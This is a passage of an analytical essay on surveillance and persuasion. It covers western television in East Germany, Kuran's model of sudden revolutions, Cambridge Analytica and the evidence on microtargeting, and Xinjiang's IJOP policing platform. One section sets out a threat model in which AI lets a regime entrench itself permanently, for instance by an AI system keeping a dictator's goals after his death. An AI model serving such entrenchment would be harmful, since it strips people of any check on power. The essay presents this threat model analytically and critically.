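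Kern and Hainmueller found that western television made young East Germans more supportive of the regime. It raised agreement with three statements, such as one about feeling closely attached to East Germany, by about 0.2 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. It also raised viewers' satisfaction with their leisure by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Kern and Hainmueller conclude that people mainly watched for entertainment, and that a few hours' escape each evening made life in East Germany more bearable. They found only weak evidence that news about unemployment and crime had put viewers off the West.

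Applications to emigrate show the same pattern, and East Germans who applied risked losing their jobs. Within the Dresden district, residents of counties without western television filed 6.0 applications per 1,000 inhabitants a year, compared with 2.8 in counties with full or partial reception. This comparison rests on only 16 counties, but it doesn't depend on people answering a questionnaire honestly. In the town of Weissenberg, where residents had illegally put up a satellite dish, local officials pleaded with the authorities to let it stay. They reported that attitudes to the regime had improved and that everyone who had applied to leave had withdrawn their application. In August 1988, the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, lifted almost all restrictions on private dishes.

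This is the kind of distraction Huxley described, and researchers have measured its effect. It came from a foreign broadcaster that also carried critical news about the GDR. It made the regime slightly more popular but did not prevent its collapse.

### Why a well-informed state fell

In the same survey that winter, 64 per cent of respondents largely or fully agreed that they were convinced of the Marxist-Leninist worldview, and 78 per cent felt closely attached to the GDR. The Wall opened less than a year later, and in the free election of March 1990 the ruling party's successor won about 16 per cent of the vote. Opinion may have changed in the meantime, and the survey covered only young people. But some respondents had probably given the safe answer, even though their answers went into a sealed urn.

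Kuran used his idea of preference falsification to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. In his account, a person who privately opposes a regime will say so in public only once a certain number of others have. He calls this number the person's threshold. It depends on how much they dislike the regime, how much hiding that dislike bothers them, and how dangerous they think it is to speak.

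Suppose that all 100 inhabitants of a small town oppose the government. One will protest alone. The next two will each join if they see two protesters, the fourth needs to see three, the fifth needs four, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. The first person therefore stands in the square and nobody joins her. Now suppose that one of the two people who needed to see two protesters has a bad day at work and becomes willing to join just one. There are then two protesters, so the third person joins, then the fourth, and so on until the whole town is in the square.

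Nearly everyone's private opinion is the same in both cases. A secret police with a perfect record of the inhabitants' opinions would have listed 100 opponents before and after, but could not have worked out from the list when they would act. It would also have to know their thresholds, which shift with the news and which people often do not know themselves until the moment comes.

This fits what happened in the GDR. Soviet troops put down the 1953 rising, but by 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had made clear that he would not use them to rescue the governments of Eastern Europe. On 9 October, around 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the police and soldiers there did not shoot. Each march that ended peacefully made the next one look safer to join.

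The country's leaders had plenty of warning that people were becoming less afraid. In March 1988, the postal department, which enforced the rules on broadcasting, told the Politburo that demands for satellite television were growing "more and more brazen" and that fines no longer worked. Local party officials warned that taking down one large dish would lead to confrontations with thousands of people. The regime also counted applications to emigrate in each district. The Stasi had held the country together mainly by preventing people from finding out how many others agreed with them. That worked for a long time, but it left everyone, including the government, unable to tell how little it would take to end the regime's control.

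Kuran's model fits almost any revolution, or the lack of one, after the fact, because nobody measured the thresholds it relies on. More usefully, it implies that information helps a regime most at the very beginning. If the police arrest the lone protester before anyone sees her, she can't prompt others to join, and an AI model that reads every message might find her sooner than informers would. Once 70,000 people are in the street, everybody can see who is protesting, and the outcome depends on what the police do next.

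### Could AI remove what ended past regimes?

Some writers think AI could make such a regime permanent. The economist Bryan Caplan began by observing that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. In Econlib (2005), he noted that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China let people live relatively normal lives again after Mao. Both regimes softened when a leader with different ideas took over.

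80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists three forces that have ended totalitarian regimes. The organisation, which advises people on careers that might do the most good, suggests how AI might remove each of them.

1. *Outside competition.* Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. A state with much better AI than its rivals might be able to conquer them, or to threaten them into submission.
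2. *Resistance at home.* Surveillance and lie detection could expose opponents before they organise, and autonomous weapons could defeat them if they did.
3. *Succession.* A dictator could put an AI system in charge of the army and the police and instruct it to keep the same goals after he dies. Many copies and error-correcting software would protect those goals from change.

80,000 Hours thinks this is unlikely. It estimates a 25 per cent chance that technology will make such entrenchment possible over roughly the next century, a 25 per cent chance that someone will then try it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt will succeed. Together, these give a risk of about 0.3 per cent. Its article *Why Orwell would hate AI* describes the risk as "much less than 1%". 80,000 Hours acknowledges that all three inputs are guesses, and the last one matters most. If an attempt had an even chance of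 success, the total would be about 3 per cent.

Caplan's own estimate is higher, but it is for a different question. In Econlib (2008), he gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. In the longer passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, he lowers this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if only one country is left. For Caplan, then, the danger depends mostly on whether any outside competitor survives. He warned that people who want a world government to deal with global catastrophes could help bring about something worse.

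The GDR is a useful test of this argument because it already had an unusual amount of information about its citizens. More information might have let the police stop the protests earlier, but it would not have brought back Soviet support. The GDR lost that support because of a succession in the Soviet Union, and a machine in East Berlin that kept the GDR's goals fixed would not have influenced who ruled in Moscow. The objection is weaker for a large power that doesn't rely on a protector. North Korea, where the Kim family has ruled since 1948, suggests that a regime can last a long time without advanced AI if it keeps its borders closed and its army loyal.

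The other objection is that repression needs people willing to carry it out. In Leipzig, the state had armed men in place, and they did not fire. 80,000 Hours accepts the point in a footnote, noting that military leaders have sometimes refused orders they considered unjust and that autonomous weapons would end such resistance. But the argument then depends on weapons that can control a city without soldiers, which cheap reading of messages does not provide. Someone would also have to build, repair and command these weapons, although that might take far fewer people than an army.

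Cheap monitoring could still make soldiers and police more obedient. An officer who would refuse to shoot if enough colleagues did the same has good reason to hide it, just as a citizen does. A government that read its officers' messages might find the doubters and replace them before a crisis, though officers who knew about the monitoring would reveal less.

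## Facebook profiles and Cambridge Analytica

The Stasi needed informers to learn about people's tastes and friendships. By the 2010s, Facebook's users were recording this information themselves, and a company could collect the records of millions of people without meeting them. Cambridge Analytica, a brand of the British consultancy SCL, obtained such records in 2014 while working for Republican campaigns in the United States. It claimed it could predict each voter's personality from data and choose advertisements to suit. When newspapers reported in March 2018 how the company had got the data, many people concluded that it had swung elections, and Chollet published his warning about feeds that both observe and steer their users.

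### Predicting traits from likes

The method came from academic psychology. Facebook users can press a "like" button to show approval of a band, a film or a friend's photograph. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) studied the likes of 58,466 American volunteers, who averaged 170 likes each. Most of the volunteers had also filled in a personality questionnaire through a Facebook app. Predicting the volunteers' traits from their likes took four steps.

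1. The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 likes. A cell held 1 if the person had liked the item and 0 if not.
2. They compressed the columns into 100 numbers per person, using a technique (singular-value decomposition) that groups likes which tend to occur together.
3. They fitted a regression, a formula that weights the 100 numbers so as to come as close as possible to a known trait, such as a person's questionnaire score.
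4. They fitted the formula on nine-tenths of the volunteers and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every tenth had served as the test.

Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model correctly identified which was which 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The figure was 95 per cent for African American and white volunteers, 88 per cent for gay and straight men, and only 60 per cent for people whose parents had separated before they turned 21 and people whose parents had not. Labelling a single stranger is harder, and false alarms would be as much of a problem as in forecasting protests, because only 4.3 per cent of the men were gay by the study's definition.

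Personality was harder to predict. The predicted scores correlated 0.43 with the questionnaire scores for openness to new experience, 0.40 for extraversion and no more than 0.30 for the other three traits, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The questionnaire is also imprecise, since people who take it twice get openness scores that correlate only 0.50. Later work has not improved much on these results. A meta-analysis described in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* found average correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 for the five traits. If the scores follow a bell curve, a model with a correlation of 0.40 correctly classifies about 63 per cent of people as above or below average in extraversion.

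The likes that helped predict a trait often had no obvious connection to it. Liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence, and fewer than 5 per cent of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page. People's likes may therefore reveal something they have carefully tried to keep private. Kosinski and colleagues warned that such a prediction could endanger someone's freedom or life even if it was wrong. That danger exists whether or not anyone can use the prediction to persuade.

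### What Cambridge Analytica had and what it claimed

Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, built a personality-quiz app called thisisyourdigitallife. About 300,000 people used it. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about their users' friends, so the app gathered information on up to 87 million people, by Facebook's estimate. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, reported these figures in its final letter to Parliament after a three-year investigation. It found that Kogan's company had passed data or predicted scores for about 30 million registered American voters to SCL (ICO, 2020). SCL's staff matched them by name, date of birth and location with the files they already held. Each voter's record then included how often the person voted, the party they probably supported, and their predicted personality. Software grouped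 similar people so that campaigns could advertise to them.

In a talk in New York in September 2016, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, said that the company could predict the personality of every adult in the United States. In his example, on gun rights, anxious and conscientious voters would see an advertisement about burglars, while agreeable people who disliked novelty would see one about a father teaching his son to hunt. The company's marketing material claimed "over 5,000 data points per individual" on 230 million adults.

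The ICO thought this was probably exaggerated. It recovered a partial list of the company's data from September 2015, in which no set covered more than 160 million people. Commercial consumer data, which anyone could buy, supplied by far the most data points. At most 30 million people could have appeared in every set, and each of them would have had a little over 4,000 data points.

The investigators also found that the company did most of its analysis with free, widely available software, and that its staff tried out standard models to see which predicted most accurately. The ICO concluded that these models were probably much less accurate on new people than on those whose data had trained them. Internal messages showed that employees doubted the predictions and worried about what their managers were saying in public.

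The ICO could not establish whether the Facebook data had influenced an election, which was the most important question, or even which of Kogan's data had gone into which campaign. It suspected that some had gone into the 2016 presidential campaign. It ruled out the Brexit referendum, because the data Kogan had passed on concerned American voters. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected that newspapers were treating the letter as an acquittal, when it was a reply to a parliamentary committee and limited in scope. The objection is fair, since several senior figures had refused interviews and some of the seized computers were damaged or encrypted. The US Senate committee that investigated Russia's 2016 campaign never saw the company's internal communications. When members of the UK Parliament asked about this, the commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, replied that the senators had not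 contacted her office for them. A data regulator looks for unlawful processing, so even complete records would not have shown whether any voter had changed their mind.

### Matching advertisements to personality

Psychologists tested the idea more directly in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), running three Facebook advertising campaigns, all for consumer products. Kosinski, who never worked for Cambridge Analytica, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that the results had confirmed psychological targeting as an effective tool of mass persuasion.

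Facebook did not let advertisers choose an audience by personality, but it did let them choose by likes. The researchers therefore looked up which likes were typical of introverts (the television series *Stargate*, for instance) and which of extraverts ("Making People Laugh"), and bought advertising to people with those likes. In the first campaign, for a British beauty retailer, they showed each audience both a sociable advertisement and a quieter one. The campaign reached 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases. The purchases per 100,000 women reached, worked out from the counts that Matz and colleagues give, were as follows:

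| | Introverted audience | Extraverted audience |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement written for introverts | 15.9 | 11.4 |
| Advertisement written for extraverts | 8.1 | 14.4 |

Women who saw the matching advertisement were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw the other one. That is about one extra sale per 19,000 women. Matching made no difference to clicks.

These figures also allow a stricter comparison, between matching and showing everyone the single best advertisement. The introverts' advertisement sold fairly well to both audiences, averaging 13.6 purchases per 100,000 women, compared with 15.1 when each audience saw the advertisement designed for it. By this comparison, matching raised purchases by about 11 per cent rather than 54, and that gain depends on a difference among the extraverts that could be due to chance.

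In the second campaign, for a crossword app, matching advertisements to personality did no better than showing everyone the advertisement written for people low in openness. Those people installed the app more than twice as often after seeing that advertisement as after seeing the other one (0.96 per cent against 0.41), while people high in openness responded about equally to both. In the third campaign, for a puzzle game, an advertisement tailored to an introverted audience got 1.3 times as many clicks and 1.2 times as many installations as the standard one. Everyone in this campaign belonged to the same audience, so the tailored wording may simply have been better in general, although Matz and colleagues offer some evidence against that.

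The more serious criticism concerns who saw which advertisement. A proper experiment assigns advertisements at random, but Facebook's delivery system shows each one to the users predicted to respond. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) explains why this makes it impossible to separate the effect of an advertisement from that of the platform's choice of audience. Perhaps Facebook showed the quieter beauty advertisement to introverts who often buy make-up, and the sociable one to introverts who seldom do. The first would then sell more even if the wording had no influence. Delivery could be very uneven. In the crossword campaign, the matching advertisement reached 18,210 people low in openness and the other reached 8,926. To explain all the results, though, delivery would have to favour the matched advertisements for quite different products, which seems less likely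 than a distortion in one campaign.

Sharp, Danenberg and Bellman (2018), in *Psychological targeting*, argued that the findings refuted the claim that psychological targeting is powerful enough to need regulation. "Refuted" is too strong for experiments with this design, but the gain over a single good advertisement was certainly small. People also have much less reason to resist persuasion when choosing a lipstick or a crossword app than when choosing a president.

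### Why a good prediction need not change a vote

Suppose a campaign wants to persuade a million voters, half of them anxious and half calm. Its advertisement about crime persuades 6 in every 1,000 anxious viewers and 2 in every 1,000 calm ones. Its advertisement about schools persuades 2 in every 1,000 anxious viewers and 6 in every 1,000 calm ones.

If a campaign shows a million voters the same advertisement, it converts 4 in every 1,000, or 4,000 people. If it knew each voter's temperament perfectly, it could convert 6 in every 1,000, or 6,000. With a model that puts 63 per cent of people in the correct half, it converts 6 in every 1,000 of those people and 2 in every 1,000 of the rest, which averages 4.52 in every 1,000. The personality profiles therefore add 520 votes, or about 0.05 percentage points.

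A better model could bring the total closer to 6,000 but never above it, because knowing that someone is anxious does not make either advertisement more convincing. If both advertisements worked equally well on anxious and calm people, knowing exactly who was anxious would add nothing. The campaign needs to know how each person would respond to each message, and a model trained on questionnaire scores does not provide that information. Nix's example about guns did not provide it either, because it only assumed that anxious people would respond to a message about burglars.

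### Small effects on very large audiences

Facebook could run experiments with many more people. On the day of the US congressional elections in November 2010, most of its adult American users saw a reminder to vote at the top of their feed, with photographs of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. Smaller groups, chosen at random, saw the reminder without photographs or no reminder. Robert Bond, James Fowler and colleagues reported the results of this "61-million-person experiment" in *Nature* in 2012, after checking a sample of several million users against public voting records. People who saw their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no reminder, and the reminder without faces had no effect. The researchers estimated that the version with photographs produced about 340,000 extra votes, including votes by friends of the people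 who saw it.

In the other well-known experiment, which concerned mood, Facebook hid some of the cheerful or gloomy posts from the feeds of about 689,000 users for a week in January 2012. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported in 2014 that people who saw fewer cheerful posts used slightly fewer positive words, by about one word in every thousand. The paper caused an outcry because nobody had asked the users for permission. The effect was real but extremely small, and it was measured only in the words people wrote, so they may have matched their friends' tone without feeling any different.

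Neither experiment showed a change in anyone's opinion of a candidate. The reminder could still affect who wins if a platform showed it only to supporters of one side, as the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain pointed out in 2014. Suppose a platform used predicted traits to pick 10 million likely supporters of one party, and 85 per cent of them did support it. If the reminder raised turnout by 0.39 points, it would produce 33,150 extra votes for that party and 5,850 for its opponents, a net gain of 27,300. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. No evidence shows that Facebook has targeted reminders in this way. But doing so would require only a rough guess at each person's party and no persuasion, which makes it more plausible than what Nix was selling.

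### What campaigns and targeting achieve

Changing which candidate people choose seems to be much harder. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments by other researchers with nine of their own. They concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on whom Americans vote for in a general election is zero. Most Americans already know which party they support, and they can learn most of what they want to know about a candidate from the party label on the ballot. Contacting voters some months ahead did have an effect, but it had worn off by election day, as Mother Jones reported.

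In one exception, Working America, which sends canvassers to people's homes, ran small randomised experiments early in the campaign to find out which kinds of voter were changing their minds. It then concentrated on those voters, who stayed persuadable until election day. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this won 5.6 more votes in the presidential race per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition. This large improvement came from measuring voters' responses instead of inferring their personalities, but it also took conversations at the door, which are slow and expensive.

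Ben Tappin, David Rand and colleagues tested tailoring in a similar way in 2023. They measured how well a set of political advertisements worked on different kinds of people, and trained a model to choose the most persuasive one for each person. They then compared its choices with showing everyone the single best advertisement and with picking one at random. On average, the tailored choices were at least 70 per cent more persuasive than either alternative, but the advantage appeared mainly for one of the two policies tested. Tailoring to several characteristics worked no better than tailoring to one. The researchers also measured only survey answers about a policy, which are easier to shift than votes for president.

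Telling people that a message has been tailored to them may not make it much less persuasive either. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* used real political advertisements that British users had seen on Facebook, and a language model judged which ones would appeal to people high or low in openness. In a pilot with 565 participants, a pop-up warning that an advertisement might be microtargeted produced no significant drop in its persuasiveness, and the advantage of matched advertisements also persisted in the main studies. The study did not compare matched advertisements with the best single advertisement.

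Campaigns in all these tests had to choose from a fixed set of messages. A chatbot that writes a new argument for each person can adapt more of what it says.

### The 2020 election experiments

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, Facebook's parent company, let academics change what consenting users saw. In an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks. For another group of Facebook users, they removed only the advertisements that campaigns had targeted at people on their own lists or at users who resembled those people. These made up 62 per cent of the political advertisements that Facebook users would otherwise have seen.

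Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on users' knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinion of the candidates. This was also true for the group that lost only the list-targeted advertisements. One reason is that campaigns showed most of their advertisements to their own supporters and asked for money more often than for votes, which is not what Nix had described. Undecided voters saw fewer political advertisements than people who had already chosen a candidate.

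The experiment detected no effect, but its results rule out only changes larger than about 2.7 net votes per 100 users, for or against Donald Trump. Joe Biden won Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin by less than one percentage point each, so a smaller effect could have decided a close state. Both parties were also advertising, and their efforts may have partly cancelled out. In their summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers put the upper limit at 30 net votes for every $1,000 spent, while earlier research on television found about 6, so Facebook advertising may well be worth a campaign's money even if it changes few people's votes.

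Other teams in the same project changed the feed itself. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists experiments on the ranking algorithm, on reshared posts and on posts from like-minded sources. None of them detectably changed how polarised users were. This is evidence against Russell's suggestion that algorithms designed to maximise clicks make people more extreme, at least over the three months the experiments lasted, but it doesn't rule out an effect that builds up over years. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta was running emergency measures against misinformation during part of the study, so its ordinary algorithm might have had worse effects.

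In the most drastic experiment, participants deactivated their accounts for six weeks. Deactivating Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Trump among participants, according to the abstract of beSpacific's *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, but the result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

The working-paper version of *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* discloses that Meta paid for the research, although the lead academic authors had the final say over the text and the analysis plan. A greater limitation for the 1984 argument is that American voters in 2020 had strong opinions, hundreds of other sources of news and two parties answering each other. A government that owned the only feed would face none of this competition, and Nazi radio was also more effective once its rivals were off the air.

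### What the affair changed

The evidence since 2018 supports the alarm about privacy much more than the alarm about persuasion. An outsider obtained data on tens of millions of people who had never used his app, and Facebook likes reveal things that people choose not to disclose. There is still no good evidence that Cambridge Analytica's personality profiles moved an election, and the better studies of political advertising make a large effect unlikely.

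Most of the public took the more dramatic view. Denham (2020) wrote in *Elizabeth Denham on the conclusion of the ICO's investigation* that how companies used people's information had become "a dinner table topic", and the affair inspired a television drama and a Netflix documentary. By 2020, more than three-quarters of Americans thought it unacceptable for social media companies to use people's data to target political advertisements, according to a survey that Allcott and colleagues cite.

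The penalties were mostly for mishandling data. The ICO fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the law at the time, and the company paid in 2019. That year the US Federal Trade Commission approved a $5 billion fine, which Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes* describes as a record. Cambridge Analytica had already closed, and Nix accepted a seven-year ban on running a British company. Facebook had restricted apps' access to friends' data in 2014, before the scandal, but it let Kogan's app keep running during a grace period.

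Since October 2025, a European Union regulation has allowed political advertisers to use personal data to target people online only if those people have explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. The regulation also forbids profiling based on sensitive data such as political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. Meta called the rules unworkable and stopped selling political advertisements in the EU.

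## Predictive policing in Xinjiang

The Stasi relied on informers to report people who were behaving oddly. Police in Xinjiang, a region in the far north-west of China, also have records of phone use, petrol purchases and electricity use, and software that picks out people to investigate. About 13 million of the region's nearly 26 million people are Uyghurs or other Turkic Muslims. Since late 2016, the authorities have sent large numbers of them to "political education" camps without trial. Many writers regard Xinjiang as the closest existing match to Orwell's Oceania, so it matters how much machine learning contributed to the policing there.

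Police in Xinjiang use predictive software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), supplied by a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor. In March 2016, CETC announced that it had won a government contract for a program meant to predict terrorism by collating information about citizens' everyday behaviour and flagging anything unusual.

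### What the platform collects and flags

Much of what outsiders know about the IJOP comes from an app that police and other officials use to communicate with it. In early 2018 the campaign group Human Rights Watch obtained a copy dating from November 2017, in the middle of the mass arrests. It hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer the app. *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in May 2019, describes the app's screens and the code behind them. The researchers had no password, so they never saw the central system at work.

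The platform automatically collects footage from cameras, some of which recognise faces, and data from devices that record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. At some checkpoints, gates that seem only to check faces and identity cards also copy the serial numbers of people's phones without their knowledge. Drivers have to swipe an identity card to buy petrol. The platform also draws on records of electricity use and parcel deliveries. Officials type in the rest, including a person's height, blood type, bank account and relatives, and the colour of their car.

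Very little of the behaviour that triggers an alert is criminal. The platform flags people who buy petrol for a car registered to someone else, use more electricity than normal, stay abroad "too long" or leave their home district without permission. It also flags phones, cars and identity cards that disappear from its records. Officials must check phones for 51 internet tools that the authorities consider suspicious, including WhatsApp and many of the virtual private networks (VPNs) people use to get round censorship.

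Some alerts flag people only because of something a relative has done. One category covers the relatives of anyone who has started using a new phone number. Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 get a new number in a year, and each has four relatives in the town. If no two of them share a relative, this rule alone would flag 400 people, or 4 per cent of the town.

### From an alert to a camp

An alert reaches an officer's phone as an "investigative mission" with the person's name, identity number and supposed problem. The officer questions the person or their relatives and fills in a form, choosing many of the answers from menus. For unusual electricity use, the options include new appliances, renovation, farming and "no explanation". The officer then records whether the person seems suspicious and needs further investigation. When the platform recognises someone at a checkpoint, the code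 provides three responses: collect information, hold the person for questioning, or arrest them immediately.

Human Rights Watch (2020) followed one woman, whom it calls Ms. T, through this process using a leaked spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture. The spreadsheet, entitled "List of IJOP Trainees", names more than 2,000 detainees. According to Ms. T's entry, she received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. The platform recorded the length of each call to the second and flagged her for "links to sensitive countries". Human Rights Watch called the number and reached her sister.

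Ms. T's sister said police interrogated Ms. T around the detention date on the list and asked specifically about the sister because she lives abroad. Officials then sent Ms. T to a camp. The sister later heard through an intermediary that Ms. T was working in a factory and could go home only at weekends. She believes this is forced labour, because Ms. T had been training for a different career. No judge or prosecutor seems to have approved any of this, although China's constitution requires one of them to approve an arrest.

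Other entries go back much further. Officials detained one man because he had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s and let his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s. They detained another because he had not paid rent on his land. They gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for only about a tenth of the detainees, and accused no one in this group of violence. About four in five of the group were on the list because of something a relative had done.

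Uyghurs living abroad recognised 18 names on the list as members of their immediate families, and two experts judged it authentic. But it includes only people whom officials detained, so it can't show how many others they investigated but didn't detain.

A leaked police bulletin gives the missing figure for one week. The platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in four southern prefectures between 19 and 25 June 2017, according to the translation in Inkyfada's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 14 English* (2019). The bulletin is one of the China Cables, classified documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published in November 2019. A specialist in such documents told ICIJ that they matched the official templates exactly. The table combines the bulletin's figures with those in The Irish Times' *China Cables*.

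| What happened to the people flagged | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Criminal detention | 706 | 3% |
| Preventative surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Police could not yet detain them | 5,508 | 23% |
| Outcome unknown | 419 | 2% |

Excluding the 5,508 people whom police could not yet detain, officials locked up 87 per cent of those the platform had flagged. At least in that week, the officers' checks kept few of them out of detention.

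### Rules, machine learning and labour

Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the IJOP seems to run on simple if-then rules. For instance, if a car's driver is not its registered owner, the platform prompts an officer to investigate. A clerk with a card index could apply this rule, but the software joined records from many agencies and applied such rules to everyone at once. Machine learning certainly helped the police identify people by recognising faces in camera images, but this does not predict what those people will do. Outsiders do not know whether the central system also used a trained model to decide who was dangerous.

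The rest of the work took many people. From 2014, the authorities sent 200,000 officials from government agencies and state companies to visit households and report on them. That is about one visitor for every 130 inhabitants, not counting police, whereas the Stasi had one full-time employee for every 176 East Germans. The comparison is rough, because the visitors had other duties and the 200,000 may include people who served in different years. From October 2016, the authorities also made officials stay regularly in Muslim families' homes. *The Karakax List*, a study of another leaked file on detainees, also describes the state's methods of governing Xinjiang as labour-intensive.

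An official who had carried out the platform's instructions told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that it assigned more checks than he and his colleagues could have finished if they had taken them all seriously. When the platform lost track of a villager, they would ask him whether he had been working in the fields and hadn't gone anywhere. If he said yes, they entered that in the form. The app scored officials on completing their tasks, which gave them an incentive to do this. Russell used Goodhart's law to predict that citizens would try to raise their scores, and here it applied to the officials. Their answers went back into the platform, so it was also collecting false information.

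The same official said that local arrest quotas had led them to detain people at random, including drunkards, people who argued with their neighbours and people they thought lazy. Where this happened, officials had decided how many people to detain before they had any reason to detain them. This is one person's account, and other districts may have behaved differently.

The records were less connected than the platform's name suggests. When an identity card dropped out of the system, the officer could choose "left Xinjiang" from a menu of explanations. Human Rights Watch points out that a platform linked to its counterparts elsewhere in China would already have had this information. The menu also included "subjected to political education", so the platform apparently could lack a record that the state had detained someone.

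There is no public evidence that the IJOP predicted anything accurately, and the detentions are not evidence that it did. The government says it arrested 12,995 terrorists in Xinjiang between 2014 and early 2019. The platform flagged nearly twice that many people in one week, in only part of the region. By the government's own count, most of the people the platform flagged over those years cannot have been terrorists.

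### The government's case and the number of detainees

OHCHR (2022), the UN human rights office's assessment of Xinjiang, sets out the Chinese government's justification. The government says that between 1990 and the end of 2016, separatists and extremists carried out thousands of attacks in Xinjiang that killed large numbers of people. Attacks in other Chinese cities killed scores more, and some Uyghurs joined armed groups in Afghanistan and Syria. In May 2014 the government began a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism, and it says there have been no attacks in Xinjiang since 2016. It describes the camps as vocational training centres for people who had committed "minor offences", and says they also reduce poverty.

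The violence was real, although outsiders can't check its scale because the government controls nearly all the information about it. But OHCHR found China's legal definitions of terrorism and extremism so broad that they could cover legitimate protest and ordinary religious practice. An end to attacks also wouldn't show that the platform had chosen the right people, because a state that locks up a large enough part of a population will catch some would-be attackers even if it chooses at random.

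Estimates of the number of detainees vary widely. In 2019, Human Rights Watch cited credible estimates that the camps held up to one million people. LiCAS.news' *Big data program in China targets Xinjiang's Muslims* puts the number detained since early 2017 at up to 1.8 million. Both estimates can be right, because the lower one counts people in the camps at one time and the higher one includes everyone who had passed through. Such numbers are possible at the rate reported in the leaked bulletin. At 15,683 people a week, the four southern prefectures would have sent about 815,000 people to the camps in a year, but there is no evidence that the week was typical.

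The UN office asked the government for official data in March 2021 and received no formal response. It interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge, 26 of whom said they had been detained or had worked in the region's facilities, and it used leaked documents only where other sources agreed with them. It could not confirm any estimate of the total number of detainees, but it concluded that large-scale arbitrary detention had occurred at least between 2017 and 2019. The office added that this may amount to crimes against humanity (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. cites possible crimes against humanity in China’s detention of Uyghurs*, 2022). It also found the allegations of torture credible (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *UN report finds it ‘reasonable to conclude’ forced labour present in Xinjiang*, 2022). China firmly opposed the release of the assessment (The Geneva Observer, *Note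 verbale on China's position*, 2022).

### Obedience and belief

There is good evidence that people in Xinjiang changed their behaviour. A man Human Rights Watch calls Alim spent several weeks in a police detention centre. For a week after his release he could go anywhere, but then an alarm went off when he entered a shopping mall. The police told him to stay away from public places. After another alarm at a checkpoint, he stayed at home for weeks and stopped going to internet cafes with a friend.

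Vague rules made people even more cautious. A driver whose phone the police had searched said that nobody knew which apps or websites were unlawful, so people could only guess what to avoid. Many of the people Human Rights Watch interviewed had stopped saying anything of substance to relatives or neighbours, or on social media. The police sometimes acted even against people they considered harmless. The Intercept (2021) describes a case from leaked police files in Urumqi, the regional capital. Officers looking for members of an online travel group rounded up a Uyghur man who had never heard of it. They wrote that they did not suspect him, but confiscated his phone anyway.

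The camps were also supposed to change what people thought. Human Rights Watch describes detention there as lasting until officials were sure of a person's loyalty, or had instilled it. Detainees who talked back went to stricter sections, and officials decided who could leave, so almost anyone would profess loyalty. An official record that a detainee had reformed is therefore no evidence of what the detainee believed.

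There are no surveys of Xinjiang comparable to those that Germans answered decades after Nazi rule. Residents would take a serious risk by answering a stranger's questions about the government honestly, and people who left may already have had different opinions from those who stayed. The UN office had to do most of its interviews remotely.

The authorities kept watching people who had completed political education, which suggests that they did not expect it to have changed many minds. After one man left a camp in 2017, his identity card still set off alarms at checkpoints, and he could not leave his home district without police permission. *The Karakax List* argues that the state has replaced trust with control, and calls this the state's greatest long-term liability.

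### Police, courts and prisons since 2023

The IJOP predates large language models, and the state has since built other systems elsewhere in China. In January 2020, CETC built an IJOP for about $43 million in Yinchuan, the capital of another region with a large Muslim minority, according to a procurement document that Human Rights Watch found. It is unclear how the authorities there use it.

The most detailed recent account is by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party’s AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that advises the Australian government. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, paid for it. The evidence comes largely from Chinese tenders, state media and official announcements, and officials and suppliers often have reasons to exaggerate what their systems can do. The status of the main examples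 differs a good deal:

| Who | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Police in Weiyuan County, Gansu | Analyse suspects' movements and vehicles, with help from the language model DeepSeek | In use, according to the police (2025) |
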